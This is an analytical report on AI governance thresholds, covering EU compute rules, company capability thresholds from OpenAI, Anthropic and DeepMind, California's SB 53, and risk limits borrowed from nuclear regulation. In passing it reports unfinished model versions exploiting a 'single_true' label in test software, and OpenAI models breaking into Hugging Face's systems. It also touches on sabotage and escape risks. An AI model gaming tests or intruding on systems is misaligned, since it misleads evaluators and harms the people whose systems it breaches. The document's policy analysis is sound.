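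The Commission expects few modifications at present to reach a third of the original model's training compute, but it calls the test forward-looking because more may qualify as modifiers use more compute. Some modifiers already do more than light fine-tuning. *Thomson* (2026), the technical report on the model of the same name, describes how its developers continued pre-training an open model on private data and then applied reinforcement learning. The compute for both stages would count toward the third.

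A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original total instead uses a fixed figure, which is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The fixed figure can be much lower than a third of the actual total. If the example developer released its model after pre-training, at 8 × 10^24, a modifier who knew that total could use about 2.7 × 10^24, while one who couldn't estimate it could use only 3.3 × 10^22, an eightieth as much. Original developers can therefore spare customers who modify their models some duties by publishing the total.

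Suppose a second company takes the 8 × 10^24 base model and does the reinforcement learning itself. Its 3 × 10^24 operations are 37.5 per cent of the original compute, so it becomes a provider. Developers must count the compute behind any model they start from, so its total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the systemic-risk duties appear to apply. If it used only 2.5 × 10^24 operations, the total would still be above the threshold, at 1.05 × 10^25, but its operations would be 31 per cent of the original compute, and neither company would normally have systemic-risk duties.

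The AI Office's draft would have covered that second case by imposing the duties whenever the two companies' compute added up to more than 10^25 and the modifier knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. The draft also set the one-third test against the legal threshold, so anyone who used more than about 3 × 10^24 to modify a systemic-risk model became responsible for it. The final test uses a third of the original model's compute instead, which makes the limit ten times higher for someone modifying a 10^26 model. The Commission argues that adding a given amount of data takes more compute on a larger model, and that a relative test treats models of all sizes equally. A relative test is a sensible measure of a modification's size but a poor guide to its danger, because some dangerous changes, such as removing a model's safeguards, take far less than a third of the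 original compute.

California has no equivalent test, and its law is ambiguous about modifiers. The total includes the original run, so a company that slightly modifies a 10^26 model might become a frontier developer. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the company's own compute counts. On that reading, fine-tuning another company's frontier model creates no duties under SB 53 unless the modifier itself uses more than 10^26 operations. On either reading, California's law does not cover the example model or its modifiers.

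In California, the original developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model. The largest developers explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide when a change is substantial enough to require a new report.

### Computing that a training total leaves out

A model also uses compute each time it answers, a process called inference. Developers can often get better results by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem several times, or by connecting it to tools and software that guide its work. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, compares the AI Act, Biden's order and the UK's voluntary arrangements and finds that none attaches duties to inference compute. The same calculation can therefore count toward a threshold when a model writes its own training data but not when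 it answers a customer.

Lawmakers would struggle to add inference compute to the existing thresholds. The total depends on how many people use a model and what they ask it to do, so developers can't know it before release. Counting it would therefore not give early notice, which is one of the main reasons for using compute thresholds. A popular but harmless chatbot would also accumulate a huge total. Ansari accepts that training thresholds remain useful for finding models that deserve scrutiny, but argues that separate rules are also needed for models in use.

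Distillation creates a second omission. A smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" and inherits some of its ability. In the EU, the student's developer counts the compute used to generate those outputs, if they are not public, but not the compute used to train the teacher. If training the teacher took 10^26 operations and generating non-public outputs took 2 × 10^24, the developer adds only the 2 × 10^24 to the student's total.

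Casper and colleagues consider the omission of teacher models' compute serious enough to undermine a compute rule. They point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model distilled in part from its developer's more powerful R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 excludes the compute used for R1. Casper and colleagues read the Commission's draft as counting teacher models' compute, but the final guidelines expressly exclude it. New York's legislators likewise removed a clause on distilled models from the RAISE Act.

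The argument for excluding the teacher's compute is that several students can share a teacher, and counting its full compute toward each would put even very weak students above the threshold. But the exclusion also means that a capable student can have a low compute count. The Commission's rules may still cover some students, since it treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle and mentions distillation when explaining why it defines "model" broadly. The duties that apply to a teacher might then also apply to its developer's own distilled version, but not to a student trained by an unrelated company.

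Inference and distillation both mean that a model can reach a given capability with a training total below the threshold.

### Who checks the total

Regulators depend largely on what developers tell them. In the EU, a developer's notification must give its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer arrived at it. That precision matters near a threshold. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, accepts an estimate to one significant figure as disclosure. At that precision, the example's 1.1 × 10^25 becomes 1 × 10^25, and the actual value could be on either side of the threshold.

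The European Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give developers a reason to report honestly, but an evaluation measures a model's capabilities, not the compute used to train it. California's transparency reports do not have to include training compute, so outsiders cannot use them to check whether a company just below 10^26 operations has counted correctly.

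*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also by Ansari, found no independent technical system in the EU, the US or the UK for confirming that a reported total is accurate or that a developer has disclosed all its training runs. The most practical source of outside evidence is cloud companies' billing records, which already show the type of chip and the hours used. However, each company sees only its own customers' use, and a developer using its own data centre has no outside supplier with records to check. In tests on ten model designs, software recognised AI training from power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work. Nvidia's H100 chips contain counters that track operations, but engineers built them to find faults, and chip owners could tamper with them. Secure counters would take an estimated 18 months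 to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Accounting controls could be introduced sooner. Casper and colleagues want developers to submit an itemised report that explains each activity, shows the calculation and justifies every exclusion. An auditor could compare this report with purchase and usage records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend giving auditors access to training processes and to records of how a company allocates its compute. They divide audits into four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on information from the company. An auditor could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the researchers judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

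## Capability thresholds in company safety policies

Even an accurate compute total does not show what a model can do. AI companies therefore use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. Each threshold describes an ability and calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of that policy's latest major rewrite by the research institute GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU drew on them.

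### From a harm to a test score

OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons is a convenient one to follow, because the company publishes its test scores.

A company first names a harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In biology and chemistry, the harm is an increase in attacks with known agents by terrorists and other non-state groups.

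OpenAI then sets thresholds for the abilities that would make this harm more likely. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice (anyone with basic technical training) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares this help with the tools available in 2021, so help that a search engine already offered doesn't count. A model reaches the next threshold, "Critical", if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can run the whole engineering process without people.

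OpenAI can't ask novices to build weapons, so it tests something nearby. Its staff suspect that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, especially working out why an experiment failed. For each test the company sets an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have the ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results for Astra, which the company released on 3 September 2026:

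| Test | Indicative threshold | Where the threshold comes from | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols (108) | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60) | 80% | The experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
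| Errors in unpublished protocols (156) | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column adjusts for refusals, because OpenAI trains its models to decline dangerous questions and a model can decline a question it could have answered. This adjustment determines the result on the tacit-knowledge test, where the two scores differ by the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions.

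OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of its leaders, weighs test scores with other evidence, can order deeper studies, and makes a recommendation that the company's leadership accepts or rejects. Astra passed three of the four indicative thresholds, but OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may be saturated, meaning recent models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. As a precaution, the company treats Astra as High, but says laboratory studies with human participants might change its mind.

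The last step is to apply safeguards. A High model needs strong security during development and protections against misuse before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate ones.

The indicative thresholds are weaker at the Critical level, where there is no obvious group of experts to compare with. OpenAI introduced three new biology tests with Astra and concedes for each that setting a threshold "is difficult". In one, the model must predict how small changes to a human protein affect its function. After internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, the company set the threshold at 0.60, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Astra's best result was 0.40. OpenAI also retired a test in which the model had to pick the one protein out of five that binds to a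 target. The threshold was 30 per cent, and Astra scored zero, down from its predecessor's 7.6 per cent. Some earlier, unfinished versions of the model had inferred that each set contained a single right answer from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true".

Anthropic doesn't tie its thresholds to fixed scores. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in effect since 8 July, sets its higher biological and chemical threshold at a model that could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists able to guide the development of a new weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The team using the model might have millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates. The company's own experts use all the available evidence to argue whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic stopped naming the tests in advance in October 2024,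 arguing that fixed tests can miss new risks, that they can be stricter than the threshold they represent, and that they went out of date too fast for its board to approve each one.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework falls between the two. The company calls its thresholds critical capability levels and runs "early warning" tests, with alert thresholds set so that a model should cross them before it reaches a critical capability level.

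Outsiders can see when a model passes a fixed score, but the score may be a poor measure of the ability it is meant to measure. Anthropic's approach can take in better evidence as it appears, but it leaves outsiders little to check except the quality of the argument.

### Three thresholds for automated AI research

All three companies have a threshold for AI that does AI research. If models speed up the work of improving models, new abilities could arrive faster than anyone can test them or build safeguards.

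| Company | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | Twice the rate of progress, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None |
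| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Could fully automate any Google team working on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost | Substantially faster progress, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate |

A model needs to satisfy only one of the two conditions in Anthropic's row, and the same is true of OpenAI's Critical level.

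Anthropic's twofold and OpenAI's fivefold speed figures are further apart than they look. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much compute and make their methods three times as efficient, which together is worth a ninefold increase in compute. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an increase of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. OpenAI's Critical figure means fitting five years into one, which from the same starting point would be 9^5, or about 59,000-fold. OpenAI's own illustration is a step like the one from its o1 model to o3 taking four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Neither company explains in its policy why it chose its multiple.

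OpenAI uses a test score as an indicative threshold for High, the lower of its two levels for self-improvement. It collected 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and gave them to Astra. The model scored 78.05 per cent, which corresponds to 32 of the 41. This was below the threshold, so OpenAI put Astra below High. With so few bugs, each one changes the score by 2.4 points. The test also covers only one part of a researcher's job, and the percentage of bugs fixed is only an indirect measure of whether a model matches "a very good mid-career engineer". OpenAI used the result alongside four others, on tasks such as training a small language model quickly. It had already dropped two older measures, one because it was close to saturated and the other because it contained problems that no model could have solved under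 the test conditions.

### How Anthropic's research threshold changed

Anthropic has reworded its threshold in this area repeatedly, and its published notes make it possible to follow the changes one at a time.

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to keep itself running and spread without human help. The tests were placeholder tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. On 15 October 2024 Anthropic demoted this threshold to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing and preparation but doesn't by itself require stronger safeguards. It said it had picked the original level to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed such abilities called for the next tier of protection. The same revision added the policy's first threshold for AI research, which covers models that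 can significantly advance AI development.

On 31 March 2025 Anthropic split the new threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. If a model crossed AI R&D-4, the company had to set out the main ways a model with goals of its own might cause harm and explain how it had dealt with them.

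Models then began to come close to the threshold. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had anticipated this problem when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, and had promised then to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not it crossed the threshold. It published the report on Opus 4.6 the same day as the announcement. Anthropic therefore applied the safeguard before conceding that a model had crossed the threshold, which is what a cautious company should do when its measurements stop being decisive.

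Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current version has no threshold for automating entry-level research, so it no longer depends on whether a model can do a junior researcher's job, a question Anthropic's staff had struggled to answer in February. A new category serves part of the old threshold's purpose. It covers models that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, and Anthropic again promises to report on the danger they pose.

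The higher threshold remained, but it also needed rewording. In February Anthropic had described it as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier because research also depends on compute. On 2 April the company chose the first meaning. On its website, it says the edit does not significantly change the substance of the policy, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledges "some substantive changes".

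The July revision dealt with a subtler case, in which AI tools only keep progress from slowing. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without the tools, but stays at ninefold with them. The tools would then have doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold gain would take two years without them (3 × 3 = 9), but the trend would not change. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. The threshold is supposed to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and Anthropic sees a steady trend as a reason to expect progress to continue at the same rate rather than accelerate. The company adds that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

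That reasoning is fair for a threshold about runaway growth. But models could do most of Anthropic's research without crossing it, as long as progress looked steady and the models couldn't yet replace the entire research staff. The threshold dropped in February would have covered many such cases. Anthropic partly acknowledges this in its current policy, saying that earlier, more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible.

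### OpenAI reaches its Critical level

OpenAI kept the wording of its highest cybersecurity threshold, called Critical, and a model crossed it. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

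Outsiders were the first to argue publicly that OpenAI had reached the Critical level. After the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the attack appeared to meet the definition of Critical. OpenAI disagreed about its existing models and rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model at the time, as High. But on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development that had played no part in the break-in. The company confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September and released the model two days later.

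Astra's results show that a single score can be weak evidence of what a model can do. Astra got 100 per cent on a test of turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of them in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different published one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after the end of Astra's training data, and had its experts run the model on real software without giving it any hints. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, and needed another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release, which had protections that the first copy lacked. It took control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

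Irregular, an outside security firm, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could have cited those failures, but OpenAI relied on its own experts' tests and declared Astra Critical.

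It is harder to say whether OpenAI then kept its promise to halt. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and a longer hold on the largest planned run. The company also stopped any work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. It continued smaller-scale training, and restarted the large run on 28 August. On a strict reading, "halt further development" requires more than this. OpenAI could answer that the duty to halt lasts only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and that it did not formally place Astra at the Critical level until 1 September, when it believed it had them. The framework leaves both judgements to the company, with no outside body to decide them, and has no rule for when a model might be Critical but nobody is sure.

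Under the safeguards, staff must pause a flagged activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute cost of the work it covers. At release, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but the rewrite came late. The company did not promise to "evolve" the framework until 18 August, citing the break-in, the early evidence about Astra and the need to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the work was under way. OpenAI judged and released Astra under the April 2025 definition. Who was left to do the work is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July.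 According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the company denies this and maintains that the team still exists.

### Better measurement or moved goalposts

Critics accuse companies of moving their thresholds as models reach them. The companies answer that the early thresholds were guesses, which testing has since improved. The documented revisions go in both directions:

| Date | Company | Looser | Stricter |
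|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Autonomous replication no longer triggers safeguards; longer gap between tests; fixed safety buffer dropped | New threshold for AI research |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion dropped; safeguards may fall if a rival releases a comparable model without them | Self-improvement becomes a category of its own |
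| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Unconditional promise to pause dropped | Regular public risk reports and safety roadmaps |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | None | Its oversight trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Research threshold excludes steady progress; fewer staff are sure to see unredacted reports | Must disclose when it removes material from public reports |
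| August 2026 | OpenAI | None | Wider monitoring and stricter isolation; rewrite of the framework announced |

The October 2024 revision of Anthropic's policy supports both sides. The first policy required a safety buffer, so that testers would catch a dangerous ability before models had six times as much effective compute (a measure of computing power that also counts better methods). Anthropic later concluded that nobody could predict abilities well enough to justify a particular buffer, which is a good reason to drop the number. It also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The new policy allowed six months between rounds instead of three. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed, worse tests, which may well be true, but the company had also just missed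 the old deadline.

The timing of the May 2025 change looks worse. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its "ASL-3" security standard had to stop, and eight days later it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It argued that the main biological risk the standard addresses is large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affect this risk. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it a year earlier, when no model was awaiting release under the standard.

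Timing alone can't settle the dispute, since a company is most likely to discover that its wording is vague when it has to apply it to a real model. The content of a revision is more informative. Many of the edits concern measurement, and the companies' defence of those is convincing. Anthropic's promise to pause, however, concerned what the company would do when a model reached a threshold. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, Anthropic could release a model only if it was far enough below the next threshold or already had the safeguards that the threshold required. The 2026 policy keeps thresholds but turns the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. The stated reason for this change is competition, not better tests. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the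 least careful set the pace, but concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Semafor summarised the change as dropping a pledge to pause, and quoted a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic still promises to delay its work as needed if it is clearly ahead with a model that crosses the research threshold, or if every competitor at that level can make a strong case that its own models are safe. To judge either condition, Anthropic would need knowledge of its rivals that a company seldom has. GovAI on balance prefers honesty about such constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, and thinks the effect will depend on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies react.

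Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk but, under its revised April 2025 framework, would consider releasing "high" ones with suitable protections. This change is smaller than it sounds, because the first framework rated models after their safeguards were in place. A more important clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise, and OpenAI stays more protective than the competitor.

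OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, which it considers a problem for society at large and a poor fit for its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he pointed out that the framework's 2023 version had defined a Critical level at which a model could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief contrary to their own interests. Such a model would surely be capable of severe harm. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later.

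### What California requires

Until 2026, a company could rewrite its thresholds without having to explain why. California's SB 53, in force since January of that year, changed this for developers above both the law's compute threshold and its revenue threshold. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what safeguards apply when a model reaches them. The developer must comply with the framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

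The law doesn't set the level of a threshold. A company may set one very high, or raise it as a model approaches it, and still comply if it publishes the change and gives a reason. It can give the reason after the change has taken effect, and no official has to accept it. A company can't lawfully keep a strict threshold on its website and quietly ignore it, which gives companies some incentive to promise less.

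Anthropic and OpenAI have also separated their legal compliance documents from their better-known safety policies. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to address California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, and described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for the new document. One reason for the split is that California's law covers smaller harms than OpenAI's own policy does. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while the policy starts at thousands.

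SB 53's duty to justify changes applies to the compliance framework that a company publishes under the law. If Anthropic rewords its research threshold again, it has to justify the change under SB 53 only if the change also materially alters that framework. Anthropic has promised to publish each new version of its own policy, with a record of the differences, by the day it takes effect, which is sooner than the law requires. But that promise is part of the policy, so the company can revise it too.

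## Harm thresholds and acceptable risk

The harm thresholds in AI rules, such as the 50 victims or $1 billion of damage in California's SB 53, cover only the size of an outcome. Anyone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know what probability of that outcome is acceptable, and neither the state laws nor the EU's AI Act gives a figure.

### Where the harm figures came from

| Text | People | Money | Stated reason for the level |
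|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | None |
| SB 53 in early July 2025 | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | None |
| SB 53 as enacted in September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | None |
| RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it in 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | None |
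| RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Alignment with California |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None |

SB 1047 applied its $500 million threshold to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and to crimes committed by a largely unsupervised model. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the threshold was "mass casualties", with no dollar figure. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) also covers other grave harms of comparable severity, and its findings include no reason for choosing $500 million. The bill provided for yearly inflation adjustments, but SB 53 does not, so at 3 per cent inflation its $1 billion threshold would be worth about $740 million in today's money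 after ten years.

The figure of 50 people was a late, unexplained change. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) published amendments that the bill's author had accepted. The committee explained many of them, including a new revenue threshold to spare start-ups and a 24-hour deadline for urgent incidents. The change from 100 people to 50 appears only in the marked-up text, after a sentence about "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". Halving the number of victims is more than a clarification, because it extends the law to smaller disasters.

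A second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in September, lists the kinds of harm the bill covers: a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes unsupervised, or escaping control. The committee argues that each of these used to require expert knowledge, so frontier models add to the risks that society already accepts from tools such as search engines. This argument supports the choice of harms but doesn't justify the 50-victim threshold.

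New York's legislature originally set the threshold at 100 people. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the governor and legislators agreed to rewrite the law largely to align it with California's language, which included the lower figure. This alignment is the only recorded reason for any of the numbers.

The casualty and money figures don't seem to come from a common scale. At 100 people and $1 billion, lawmakers were treating one victim as equivalent to $10 million of damage. When California cut the number of people to 50 and kept the $1 billion, the implied figure doubled to $20 million. OpenAI's "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars, both read at their lowest, imply about $100 million. Lawmakers can write such a rule without putting a price on a life, but a drafter who had worked out how the two harms compare would probably have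 changed both numbers together.

Some of the wording around the number matters as much as the number itself. The July version of SB 53 covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the enacted text in AGORA covers only a single incident. If someone used a model to poison 20 people in each of four cities, the July wording would probably have combined the 80 victims, while a court could read the final wording as treating each city as a separate incident below the threshold. Serious injuries, which the law doesn't define, count the same as deaths. The legislature also decided late in the process to exclude falls in a company's share price from property damage, to answer the bill's opponents.

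### A harm without a probability

SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material" risk of an outcome above the threshold, but doesn't quantify either word. Suppose one model has a 1 in 20 chance of helping someone kill 45 people, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone kill 60. Only the second could count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, although the first would lead to 375 times as many deaths on average.

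This vagueness does limited damage in a law that mainly requires disclosure. It would have mattered more in SB 1047, which prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The New York State Senate's original *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, contained the same kind of ban. A developer would have had to guess what probability a court might find unreasonable, and in New York a first violation could have brought a penalty of up to $10 million. The amended RAISE Act drops the ban.

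*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that different evaluators with access to the same resources should reach the same conclusion about whether a model crosses a threshold. Thresholds that rely on words such as "unreasonable" or "material" are unlikely to pass this test.

### Using risk to set capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. For example, a developer might require that releasing a model not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points. This invented example follows a template from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the fullest treatment of how AI developers might use such limits.

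Their proposal has three steps. A company or regulator first defines the acceptable risk. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces the path from an ability to a harm. For a biological weapon, the path might run from the idea through acquiring, growing and preparing the agent to releasing it. Finally, the company looks for the point on that path where a more capable model would push the risk above the acceptable level. It sets its capability threshold there, along with safeguards that should bring the risk back down. In day-to-day decisions, staff would rely mainly on the capability threshold.

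Starting from risk lets a company compare dangers across fields, because deaths and dollars are the same units in each. A company that writes its biology and cybersecurity thresholds separately may accept far more danger in one than in the other without noticing. Koessler and colleagues also observe that companies tend to ask whether an ability *could* lead to disaster and neglect how likely that is, which can make a threshold too strict. Fixing the acceptable level of risk in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is ready for release, that whatever risk it has found is tolerable.

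Koessler and colleagues advise against deciding whether to release a model on risk estimates alone. AI has caused few serious incidents, so analysts must depend on risk models and expert judgement, which are less reliable than data. The knowledge they need is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in infrastructure. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, and the numbers give that estimate "an added veneer of plausibility". Partial remedies include using outside assessors and having each assessor estimate only one step on the path to harm, so that nobody can easily manipulate the total.

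They would therefore let risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company that crossed one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They hold that regulators, rather than companies, have the most legitimacy to set the acceptable level of risk. So far companies have mostly avoided setting one. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the terms let them define those thresholds by capabilities instead of probabilities.

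Even with good estimates, the writer of a risk threshold must decide what it covers. A limit for one kind of accident should be stricter than a limit for all kinds together. US officials once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same total. The writer must also choose a period, since a 12-month limit fits a company's business cycle but could miss a weapon that takes three years to build.

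The baseline is harder to settle. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to measure the increase in risk that a model causes. But a company could argue that its model adds almost no risk because its rivals' models are already as dangerous. If every company reasoned this way, each could stay within its limit while the total risk kept rising.

### How older industries chose their numbers

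If a nuclear plant exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year, Britain's nuclear regulator treats that risk as unacceptable. It treats a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, a principle called "as low as reasonably practicable". With this middle band, officials don't have to pretend that one exact number separates safe from unsafe. Critics call the principle vague and argue that it can encourage excessive caution.

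British safety officials judged what risks people tolerate partly by looking at everyday activities such as driving. American officials compared nuclear power with coal, the main alternative source of electricity. Under the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, a plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to nearby residents' existing risk of dying in an accident. That existing risk is about 1 in 2,000 a year, so the plant should add no more than about 1 in 2 million.

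Engineers can't easily calculate a resident's risk of death, which depends on winds and evacuations as well as on the reactor. The commission therefore also uses a goal that each reactor have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of core damage, meaning that its fuel overheats. This goal has much the same role as a capability threshold in the proposal for AI. Core damage is easier to assess than the final harm, and officials can justify the goal's level by tracing it back to a risk they have decided to accept.

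Koessler and colleagues reviewed several industries and found that most regulators had copied their risk limits from elsewhere, as New York did when it adopted California's 50-person threshold. This may be why a limit of 1 in a million a year on an individual's risk of death is so common. Shipping regulators were an exception. They chose aviation as a model because it had good data and an excellent safety record, calculated its economic benefit per death, and applied that ratio to ships. They measured benefit by company revenue, which would work badly for AI if much of its value lies in scientific discoveries that never appear in a developer's accounts.

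### From 50 deaths to a yearly probability

A limit on one person's risk doesn't show how often society will accept an accident that kills many people at once. For that, regulators draw a curve with the number of deaths, *N*, along the bottom and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many, *F*, up the side. The permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises:

F = k ÷ N^a

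The constant *k* sets the overall strictness, and *a* sets how steeply the curve falls. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if *a* is 1, and a hundred times rarer if *a* is 2. The higher value reflects a special aversion to large disasters.

British limits for transporting dangerous substances, which Koessler and colleagues take from a survey of such rules, put accidents with 1,000 deaths at unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and acceptable below 1 in a million. With *a* at 1, the conversion to 50 deaths is:

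- k = 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1
- unacceptable above 0.1 ÷ 50 = 0.002, or 1 in 500 a year
- acceptable below a hundredth of that, or 1 in 50,000 a year

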